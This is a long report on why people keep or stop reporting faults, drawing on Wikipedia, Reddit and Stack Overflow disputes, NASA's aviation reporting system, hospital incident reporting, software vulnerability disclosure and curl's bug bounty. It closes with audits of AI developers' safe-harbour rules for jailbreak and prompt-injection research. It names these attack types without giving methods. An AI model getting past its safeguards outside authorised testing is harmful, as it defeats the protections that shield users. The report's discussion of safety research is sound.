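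Wikipedia's number of active editors peaked in 2007 and then fell for years. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Aaron Halfaker, Stuart Geiger, Jonathan Morgan and John Riedl, links the decline to the routine rejection of newcomers' edits. As Wikipedia became popular, experienced editors built semi-automatic tools to cope with a flood of vandalism. These tools made it quick to undo a newcomer's edit, and their users often undid well-meant edits along with malicious ones. Good newcomers whose early edits were undone were less likely to stay. Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules, which older editors had largely settled.

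Those tools did protect the encyclopedia. *Mind Your POV* (2018), a study of how Wikipedia's articles become neutral, cites earlier work by Halfaker in which undoing people's edits led to higher-quality contributions. The editors who ran the filters would have seen better work and had little reason to think anything was wrong. The filters probably explain only part of the decline, since other things changed in the same years. Fewer obvious articles were left to write, and new social networks competed for people's spare time.

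AI developers now receive large numbers of reports too, and even a small error rate in filtering them can drive away many regular reporters if it affects the same people month after month. In an invented example, 50 regular reporters each send one valid report a month. A filter wrongly rejects 10% of the reports, and half the people it rejects quit. The group shrinks by 5% a month, leaving 27 people after a year. If a useful explanation persuaded half of those quitters to stay, 37 would remain. A developer could find its own numbers by checking how many people send another report after a rejection, with and without an explanation.

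### Reddit's blackout

On 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that it would start charging for its previously free data interface, which outside software uses to read the site and post to it. AI companies were training language models on Reddit's discussions, and the chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit did not need to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free.

The charge also applied to small developers whose apps many heavy users preferred to Reddit's own. The price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests above a free limit (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025, *Reddit Rehab*). Apollo, one of these apps, had about 900,000 daily users. Its developer, Christian Selig, estimated that he would owe $20 million a year, and announced in June that he would close it. Many moderators relied on such apps for tools that Reddit's official app lacked.

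In July 2015, after Reddit dismissed a popular employee, the moderators of 2,278 communities shut them down in protest and persuaded the company to negotiate, according to MIT Media Lab's *Going Dark*. Moderators held a larger protest of the same kind on 12 June 2023. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment running on Reddit that month, reports that almost 7,000 subreddits went private. They included r/science, which had worked with Matias on the rules trial.

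The organisers had planned a 48-hour blackout, but many forums stayed closed longer, and blackouts continued on and off through June. Other moderators reopened their forums but withheld their help in other ways. Some marked ordinary forums as adult content, which, according to Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout*, prevents advertisements from running there. The moderators of r/IAmA, where well-known people answer questions, said they would no longer recruit guests.

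Reddit did not change its price. Fortune (2023) reported that Huffman said the closed forums were "not going to stay offline indefinitely", even if the company had to find new moderators. Reddit did replace some moderators. It made only narrow concessions, exempting non-commercial apps for disabled users and saying that moderation tools and academic research would keep free access. Apollo and several other apps closed on 30 June.

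Some researchers found the exemption of little use. *Reddit blackout announcements* is a collection of notices that 5,351 subreddits posted on the eve and first day of the protest. According to its accompanying page, the new prices that caused the protest also made such work unaffordable without outside funding.

The exemption for moderation tools did not last either. In August 2026 Reddit was still promising limited public access to the interface, but on 30 September it said that it would end all remaining public access in March 2027, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). Moderators' bots must move to Reddit's own developer platform, or their owners must reach an agreement with the company. The post announcing the change to moderators drew 751 comments in four days, so people were still writing to the company three years after the blackout.

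### What changed on Reddit afterwards

The blackout briefly reduced use of Reddit. Similarweb reported a 7% to 16% drop in the time people spent on the site (*Reddit Captures 7% to 16% Less Audience Time During Blackout*). Android Authority (2023) contrasted such figures with Reddit's statement that the protest had no significant effect on revenue. Within about a week, most of the site was returning to normal.

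The main evidence for the months that followed is the study by Waltenberger and colleagues, who tracked the comments of 9,125 people from January to November 2023. All of them had posted in subreddits devoted to six of the outside apps. On 30 June, the last day the apps worked, 331 of these people made their final comment, compared with about six on a normal day. The table compares the four months before the protest with the four months from August.

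| Measured by Waltenberger and colleagues | Daily average, February to May | Daily average, August to November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users who were active | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Comments by app users | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active users who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Comments by those who had threatened to leave | 463 | 273 | −41% |
| All active users of ten large subreddits | 127,200 | 126,725 | −0.4% |

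Hirschman's theory implies that the most valuable members leave first. If value is measured by number of comments, this didn't happen, because comments fell by less than the number of active users. Those who stayed each wrote about 5.7 comments a day, up from 5.3 for the whole group before the protest. But the people who had threatened to leave had been writing 6.2 a day, more than the average app user, and their numbers fell about twice as far. More than half of their activity still continued, so a developer should not assume that everyone who announces they are leaving will leave.

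Waltenberger and colleagues conclude that the closures had no discernible effect on Reddit as a whole, but a small effect would not have shown in their figures. The number of people active in the ten large subreddits varied by about 11,000 from day to day, and by a standard calculation the averages are consistent with a true fall of up to 2.6%. Among the app users in the study, about 700 fewer people were active each day, a drop of under 0.6% of the total, which is too small to show up in these averages.

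Some people tried alternatives to Reddit. Lemmy, a small network of similar forums, grew from 1,385 active users to almost 69,000 between June and July 2023. It then fell back to around 32,000, more than 20 times its original size but still far too small to threaten Reddit.

Counts of users and comments also don't measure dangerous advice, which is closer to the concern of AI safety. The forum r/canning covers preserving food at home, where a mistake can cause botulism, a potentially fatal form of poisoning. Slashdot's *Questions Raised about Quality of Reddit's New Moderators After Protest-Related Purges*, which summarises an Ars Technica investigation, reports that Reddit removed both r/canning moderators who had science-related master's degrees. Reddit also removed a moderator of r/homeautomation who had decades of networking experience and some training from an electrician.

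One of the ousted canning moderators later picked out posts that the new team had left up. 9to5Mac describes a link to an article about people who openly use unsafe methods, and a sauce recipe with no safe tested process. The new moderators had labelled the first post unsafe, but the former moderator would have removed the link. These examples show how the forum could have become more dangerous while its traffic stayed the same. They do not establish that it did, because they come from someone with a grievance and nobody counted unsafe posts before and after the change.

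Little other research exists on what happened inside individual communities. GroupLens' *The Reddit Blackout*, an early look at forums where people seek emotional support, notes how little anyone knew about this.

### Stack Overflow's strike and its deal with OpenAI

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators had a dispute with the company over AI in the same summer. After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, people began posting its answers on the site. Many looked plausible but were wrong, and moderators removed them. At the end of May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing posts merely because they suspected a chatbot had written them. It argued that moderators were falsely accusing genuine contributors and driving them away. The moderators replied that wrong answers would pile up, and that the company had given them stricter instructions in private than it had described in public.

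They began a strike on 5 June. Participants stopped handling flags, the notices that users send about spam, abuse and bad posts, and volunteers also withdrew a bot that detected spam. Users could still send reports, but the people who triaged them had stopped. Any company that relies on volunteers to sort reports, for example on a public issue tracker, faces the same risk, including AI developers.

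After negotiating with the strikers' representatives, the company gave way on the main point and agreed to let moderators remove AI-generated posts (*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, 2024). The strike ended in August, about two months after it started.

A second protest followed on 6 May 2024, when Stack Overflow announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its questions and answers. Some users deleted their own popular answers or overwrote them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended some of the accounts for a week. Press coverage described individual cases, and the number of participants is unclear.

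This was close to the data strike that Vincent and colleagues describe, in which people take back data they have already supplied. It had little chance of working, because contributors had published their answers under a licence they could not revoke, and the site kept earlier versions. They could withhold only future answers, just as someone who has reported a fault to an AI developer can withhold only future reports.

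People posted much less on Stack Overflow after these disputes, but the timing does not suggest that the company's treatment of its volunteers caused the early part of the decline. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares posting on Stack Overflow with posting on its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and on two mathematics sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. It estimates that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%. The steady decline was visible about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, four months before the strike. The data end in June 2023, so they cover at most a few weeks of the strike.

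*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) also found a significant fall after ChatGPT appeared, and attributed it to the chatbot's ability to answer questions that people used to post. The earlier study found that voting on posts stayed fairly stable, which suggests their quality had not changed much.

The moderator strike and the OpenAI deal may have made the later decline in posts steeper. Finding out would require comparing Stack Exchange sites where most moderators joined the strike with similar sites where few did. Comparing the number of posts before and after would mostly measure the effect of people using chatbots instead. AI developers could likewise mistake a drop in fault reports after a controversy for a loss of trust, when users may have switched to a coding agent that works around small faults on its own.

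### Whether protest ends cooperation

Volunteers at both sites revolted, but their goodwill does not seem to have been lost for good. Stack Overflow's moderators stopped work at about the same time, made a demand, and returned after the company met most of it. This matches the previous section's description of a strike rather than a loss of trust, since people who expect nothing from a company have no reason to negotiate with it.

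Most of Reddit's moderators came back without winning, which is harder to interpret. Some may have cared more about their forums than about the dispute. Others probably reopened because Reddit had threatened to replace them. Their return does not show that they trusted the company again. Someone can keep moderating a canning forum for its users while expecting no help from Reddit.

Waltenberger and colleagues offer another explanation. They think a fairly small group of moderators who felt unappreciated drove the protest, and that most users were never very angry about the apps. This would explain why so few people left after such a large disruption. But they inferred motives from how much people posted and did not ask people about them.

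Moderators also remembered earlier grievances. When the r/IAmA team stopped recruiting guests in 2023, it quoted its own complaint from an earlier protest that Reddit made major changes without "any apparent care" for how they would affect moderators. Moderators had also continued to cooperate after the 2015 blackout, but about three times as many communities joined the one in 2023. This suggests that a company cannot assume a dispute is over because its volunteers return to work after a few weeks.

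### Which findings apply to people who report flaws

The rules trial on r/science probably applies best to safety reporting, because it measured first-time commenters, and people who report a flaw may also be strangers who do it only once. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. A comment takes a minute, while a report with the steps to reproduce a fault can take an hour, and a friendly notice will not make up for the extra time.

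Awards and thanks mostly affect whether people come back. If 1,000 people each report a fault, and thanks raise the share who return by 2 percentage points, the developer gains 20 repeat reporters. That helps a lot if they are power users, but very little if each has only one more report to make. Restivo and van de Rijt's results suggest focusing recognition on the heaviest contributors and making it public if they agree.

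Explanations can help even when someone will only ever report one flaw, because that person may have to decide several times whether to continue. Uzonyi, for example, filed three reports about the same fault before OpenAI reopened the case. Telling a reporter what evidence is missing, or that someone will check the company's internal records, could affect the next decision. None of the Reddit studies tested this directly.

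The quick recovery after Reddit's blackout is a poor guide to what an AI developer should expect. Moderators had readers, colleagues and years of work to return to, and these ties brought many of them back even though the company had refused their demands. A person who emails a developer about a flaw usually has no such ties. Some AI users do form communities, as those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o did, but a private reporting form does not create one. Reporters who stop because of how the developer treated them may therefore have no reason to return.

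Reddit could also see immediately which forums had closed, and it could advertise for new moderators because it knew what the job was. An AI developer whose users stop reporting problems does not know which of them had something to report, and it cannot recruit someone else to report a particular fault it has never heard of.

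## Reporting records from aviation, hospitals and software security

Aviation, medicine and software have depended for decades on people who report faults that nobody else has seen. Their reporting records go back much further than those of AI developers, and they include cases where an organisation changed its promises to reporters and could observe what followed.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

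On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. United Airlines had also raised the confusing wording with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's aviation safety reporting system, says that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

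The FAA opened its own reporting programme in April 1975 and promised not to discipline people who used it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971 and also offered immunity. The FAA withdrew the offer after about a year, reports became too few to be useful, and the agency gave up the scheme. Aviation groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it. Eisenbraun gives no counts for this episode, but it is the most direct evidence in aviation that a broken promise can stop people reporting.

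Most aviation organisations opposed the 1975 programme, and according to AOPA it received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself if it wanted a reporting system. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots (*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*) and whose researchers already studied human error in flight. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

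Eisenbraun writes that reports then rose about tenfold. This does not quite fit AOPA's figure of zero, so the FAA's programme must have received a few reports eventually. Both programmes promised immunity, which suggests that the change of recipient caused much of the increase. But AOPA reports that the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, also insisted on a stronger promise of immunity, and the FAA persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the new system to their members.

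### How NASA removes names

Eisenbraun describes the procedure as it stood in 1980. A lawyer or pilot working for NASA first checked each report for crimes and accidents. NASA forwarded only those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. An analyst then read the report and telephoned the reporter if something was missing. About 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those people. The analyst then removed a strip with the reporter's details, which NASA returned as a receipt, and blotted out anything else that could identify the reporter. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours, and destroyed the original report 45 days after filing it.

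NASA kept each reporter's identity only long enough to ask questions by telephone, so it could not later reveal who they were. A fully anonymous form would have been simpler but would have prevented these calls. NASA did not breach confidentiality in any of the first 17,000 reports.

NASA also lost some information because of confidentiality. Aviation organisations supported the system only after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. A fault report would be much less useful to an AI developer if it didn't identify the model that produced the fault.

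### What immunity covers

At first, one report protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA enforcement. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end this immunity. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. He added that at least one airline was giving pilots blank forms and telling them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

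John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. Eisenbraun also cites a study that found that only about 3% of reports dealt with enforcement matters.

Under Bond's proposal, reports would have stayed confidential and the FAA still could not have used them against their authors. It could have punished only violations it learned of in some other way. The president of the airline pilots' union nevertheless told members that the FAA could "build a case" against people who gave detailed information, and this misunderstanding was still common at congressional hearings weeks later. Eisenbraun attributes much of the reaction to the FAA's poor credibility. A distrusted AI developer that tightens one rule about account bans should likewise expect users to assume that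 it has tightened the rest.

The two sides compromised later in 1979. The FAA could now record a violation but would not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they could prove they had filed within ten days and had no earlier violation since the programme began. Immunity covered only the person who filed and, as before, excluded crimes, accidents, gross negligence and deliberate violations.

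### What the number of reports shows

Eisenbraun feared that narrower immunity would reduce reporting to NASA's aviation safety system, which was then receiving more than 5,000 reports a year. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of 32,000 a year by the late 1990s. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

Pilots may have come to trust the system more, but the 1979 compromise would have increased the number of reports anyway. A captain and co-pilot had needed only one report between them when one report protected everyone, but after the compromise each needed their own. Airlines have also set up internal schemes that pass reports on to NASA, and there are far more flights than in 1979. The number of reports could have risen for all these reasons without accidents becoming more common.

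The mix of reporters has changed even more than the total. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of the early reports that Eisenbraun describes, but only 266 of 8,846 (3%) in February 2026. They may instead be using a separate programme that the FAA opened for controllers in 2008, so the drop in NASA's figures alone doesn't necessarily show a loss of trust.

NASA itself says that no one can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented, but some individual cases are persuasive. One pilot flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet, and learned only after asking three times that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. After his report, the second of its kind, NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. Bond argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified, and all his regional directors agreed. The advisory committee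 disagreed, mainly because pilots and controllers told NASA about their own mistakes, which they seldom reported to anyone else. About 70% of reports included information about human error.

### Why hospital staff don't report

Hospitals set up incident reporting partly in imitation of aviation. Because every patient has notes, researchers can check them for incidents that nobody reported. Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues did this for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in a study published in the *BMJ* in 2007. They found 324 safety incidents, of which the hospital's reporting system had picked up 54, or 17%. The system had picked up six of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient.

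In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the harmful events that reviewers identified among patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. For 62% of all the events, staff had not thought they should make a report.

In a survey published in 2006, Sue Evans and colleagues asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia what discouraged them from reporting incidents. The most common barrier was lack of feedback, which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreed discouraged them. Nearly everyone knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43% of doctors knew how to find a form, compared with 88% of nurses. Staff were least likely to report near misses and harm that develops slowly, such as pressure sores.

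Other studies give more weight to blame. In 1999 the psychologist Charles Vincent and two colleagues published a survey of 42 obstetricians and 156 midwives at two British maternity units. The main reasons for not reporting were fear that junior staff would be blamed, a heavy workload, and a belief that the case did not merit a report.

These are surveys of opinion, and people who say that managers' silence discourages them from reporting might not report more if managers replied. Evans and her colleagues later compared hospital units that received a package of staff education, easier ways to report and better feedback with units that did not. Reporting rose in the units that received the package, but the study could not separate the effect of better feedback from that of easier reporting.

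Hospital staff are also better placed to notice and report problems than AI users are. They have training and a professional duty, yet they leave most incidents unreported, often even when they don't distrust management. An AI developer should therefore expect to hear about only a small minority of faults, even if its users trust it completely. Many users will not know that the company wants to hear about a model's strange or manipulative answers.

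### From legal threats to coordinated disclosure

In software, the person who reports a fault is often someone outside the company. During the 1990s many researchers published flaws on open mailing lists, partly because companies ignored private reports. Some companies responded with legal threats. A group at Princeton broke several music-protection technologies in a public challenge in 2000, then withdrew an accepted paper about them after the music industry warned of a lawsuit under US copyright law. In 2008 Boston's transport authority obtained a court order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its ticketing system.

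Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise between security researchers and software companies, with a deadline so that a company could not delay a fix forever. CERT, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team later made 90 days a common standard. Researchers' legal risk fell more slowly. An exemption from US copyright law for good-faith security research took effect in 2016, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for such research under the main anti-hacking law.

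The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought companies and researchers together in 2015 to discuss how to disclose software vulnerabilities, and one of their working groups surveyed 414 security researchers. In NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, while 4% usually went public and 4% usually told nobody. But 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company.

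More than a quarter of the security researchers surveyed had published a flaw because a company missed a deadline for responding, and another 20% had considered it. Although 95% expected a company to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, only 58% had received such a notice. Only 15% expected payment for a report, while 70% expected regular communication.

This supports the earlier reporter model's prediction that people who expect less from private reports will switch to public ones. The group advertised the survey through its own networks and expected to reach people already interested in disclosure. The survey probably understates the problem, because researchers who had given up on companies were less likely to answer. The fear of lawsuits is hard to interpret, since most people who expressed it still reported privately.

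Legal threats continue. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and of journalists who cover hacking and data breaches, 69% said they or their employer had faced one. People with a threat to report have more reason to respond, so the true share is probably lower.

### A dispute with Microsoft

In spring 2026, a researcher using the name Chaotic Eclipse published attack code for an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's antivirus software, and just over a week later he did the same for a second flaw. He says that he had first sent Microsoft a private report and that the company dismissed it (SC Media, *Another PoC exploit released by 'BlueHammer' leaker after Microsoft dispute*). By the end of May he had published six flaws, and attackers had used three of them (Paganini, 2026, *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*).

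CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft removed the researcher's account from GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, and that he threatened to release more findings. Microsoft also hinted at legal action. After an outcry, it announced that it would not take researchers to court for publishing their findings, according to iThome's *Nightmare-Eclipse*.

In September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri. He said that he had worked for Microsoft's security response centre, which handles outside reports, and that the company had fired him (Burnel, 2026, *Windows Zero-Days*). He was still publishing flaws in November (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*).

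A dismissed employee is not a typical reporter, and his anger may have been more about losing his job than about a closed ticket. The claim that Microsoft ignored his reports is his own. Still, the case shows what a company loses when one skilled person stops using its private channel, since Microsoft learned about the flaws at the same time as the attackers.

### When recipients stop trusting reporters

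The small team that maintains curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had the opposite problem. In *The pressure*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty that paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Then people began using chatbots to write reports. Many of these reports described nonexistent flaws in such convincing detail that the team spent hours disproving them. Stenberg also came to feel that many reporters were acting in bad faith, arguing at length that trivial findings were critical but never helping to fix them.

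The curl project tried to separate honest reporters from the rest. According to LWN, it began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026.

| Period | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Payment |
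|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% | Yes, from 2019 |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Under 5% | Yes |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | None |

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how reports dropped at first, then returned in greater numbers and with much better quality. The project received twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share confirmed was at least three times as high, so the number of real vulnerabilities reported was at least six times as high. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

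After curl stopped paying for reports, it did not see the lasting drop that motivation crowding predicts. But AI tools became much better at finding flaws during the same months, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of ending payment. Almost every report now involves AI, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Payment alone doesn't explain the earlier flood of reports either, because HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, found that reports to other open-source projects that paid for them, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed mostly flat.

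Good reports were exhausting too. By late spring curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026) he announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the result as "fine". One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, which he ignored, and he could not recall any complaints. Reporters may accept a closed channel more easily when the recipient explains the closure and says when it will end.

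The pause was still risky, because it could have delayed an urgent report. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. The team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Had the report arrived during the July pause, it would have waited up to a month.

From 26 October curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. *Scrutinize our assessments* describes the policy, and Stenberg concedes that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw. After curl asked to join, Anthropic's automated scanner sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email in November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability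 it described. An expert therefore still has to read each report, however polished it looks.

At curl, the good reporters kept reporting, but the people reading the reports nearly gave up. A developer should therefore also monitor whether its triage staff can cope.

### Who may use the reports

Some researchers have also come to doubt the companies that relay their reports. In 2026 HackerOne launched a testing service that combines AI agents with human experts, and bounty hunters asked whether the company had trained the agents on their submissions. According to SC Media, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that the company does not train generative AI models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data.

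Joel Margolis, a bug bounty hunter since 2017, disputes how HackerOne reached that position. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec's summary of his account, HackerOne first advertised a product as trained on years of vulnerability data and customers' earlier bounty findings, and its co-founders withdrew the claim only after researchers objected.

It is unclear whether anyone stopped reporting because of this. Like the aviation groups that distrusted the FAA's near-collision study, researchers suspected that the recipient was using their information for its own ends. Researchers have an extra reason to care, because an AI agent trained on their old reports could compete with them for future bounties.

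### Features the fields share, and where AI differs

Pilots began to report when their reports went to a body that could not punish them. Software security has a weaker version of this arrangement. A quarter of the researchers in NTIA's survey usually reported through a third party, such as a coordinating centre. AI developers mostly receive reports themselves, and they also decide which users to ban.

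Protection also has to be hard to take back. In its guidance on safe harbours, HackerOne advises companies not to withdraw protection from research after the fact, and not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The FAA broke a similar promise in its near-collision scheme and faced the consequences years later. Its experience is relevant to companies as they extend safe harbours to AI testing.

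Reporters in all three fields also want an answer. The strip NASA returns to them confirms only that someone received the report, but many hospital staff and security researchers don't get even that. Acknowledging a report takes little work, unlike skilled triage, which the FAA pays for in aviation and which curl's small team struggled to provide.

Immunity will probably be much less useful for AI reporting than it is in aviation. A pilot who has made a mistake could lose their licence, and filing a report protects them, which explains some of the huge number of reports NASA receives. Most people who notice a chatbot misbehaving have done nothing wrong and need no protection. Immunity would mainly help people who deliberately test a model's safeguards.

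Reports about chatbots are also harder to anonymize. A useful report usually includes the conversation, and a developer that keeps logs can search them for the same text and find the user's account. Even if an independent recipient deleted the user's name, forwarding the transcript could still expose them. To protect the user, the recipient would have to rewrite the example or reproduce the fault from its own account.

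AI faults often show up as patterns across many reports. One good report of a flaw in curl is enough, because the team can reproduce the failure by running the reporter's test, but a model may give a dangerous answer once and a sensible one the next time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need to collect many reports from ordinary users and look for patterns in them, much as NASA does with pilots' reports. The paper points out that some of this now happens on social media, but only for problems that are likely to go viral.

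A developer cannot rely on a few loyal experts to reveal faults that analysts notice only after many similar reports. Suppose a model gives harmful medical advice only to people who write in a particular dialect, and analysts need 20 reports to see the pattern. If 30 people would normally report the problem and half of them stop, the developer receives 15 reports and analysts miss it.

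## Audits of AI developers' reporting rules

AI developers rarely publish how many fault reports they receive, but they do publish their reporting rules. Since 2024 several groups have compared these rules, and some have asked researchers and company staff how the reporting channels work in practice. These audits mostly describe the channels in ordinary times, before a scandal gives people a new reason to distrust a developer.

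### Seven developers in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of the companies' terms of service prohibited the tests that reveal safety flaws, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Some companies had a safe harbour, but it usually covered only traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

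None of the seven developers gave outside testers full protection. OpenAI came closer than most. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though it left the limits unclear. The review found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

The authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but they describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning and without refunds, which cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and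 email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

Researchers told the authors that uncertainty about the rules affected what they studied and whom they told. Some might test milder attacks than they otherwise would, or share a finding only with close contacts. In a talk on the work, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that people worry that testing a company will hurt their chances of getting a job there. All this comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start such research.

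### Two promises to researchers

The 2024 paper proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. One, a legal safe harbour, would commit a company not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. The company would treat their work as authorised under the main US anti-hacking law, bring no copyright claims against them for bypassing technical protections, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. The promise would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which matters for tests of image generators because some of the images are illegal to create.

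Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend accounts for good-faith research and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. But a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt, so the paper suggests two ways of telling them apart. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance, give them access through traceable keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could enforce its rules as usual but offer a transparent appeal afterwards. Vetting would mostly help people at recognised institutions. An appeal would also help a power user with no affiliation, though that user would still lose access while waiting for a decision.

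### A wider review in 2025

A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection (*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025). All six researchers had also worked on the 2024 paper, so this was not an independent check.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, University of Edinburgh researchers Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no reporting channel, and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that build their own models, only 8% had no channel.

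The researchers also counted which AI problems the policies accept and which they exclude.

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

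The problems near the top resemble ordinary security flaws, while people without security training are more likely to notice those near the bottom. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 publicly recorded incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned the content that AI systems produced, which the companies' reporting rules often exclude. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because journalists are more likely to cover a shocking answer than a stolen model.

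Safe harbours were more common than the 2024 review might suggest. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of the others. But the count does not show whether these clauses protect someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous advice.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne introduced its AI safe harbour on 20 January 2026 partly because of this gap. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the US Department of Justice's 2022 policy on security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

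A company that adopts the safe harbour described by HackerOne (2026) recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. It also gives researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports them if someone else pursues a claim. The announcement does not mention account suspensions. An exemption from the terms might remove the usual grounds for a ban, but a researcher would have to check the company's own wording.

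Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's newer safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older one for security research is on by default in new programmes. According to HackerOne's guidance, adopting either one does not change which reports a programme accepts. A company could therefore promise not to sue people for testing jailbreaks and still refuse to accept their reports.

No major AI developer appears to have announced adopting the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's launch announcement named no adopters, although it listed Anthropic among the platform's customers. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty, the fields for the AI safe harbour and the older safe harbour are both empty. Anthropic (2026) had adopted the older one for a separate disclosure programme, which it closed to new reports the same day. The fields could be empty for clerical reasons, since Anthropic's policy still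 includes its own promise not to take legal action.

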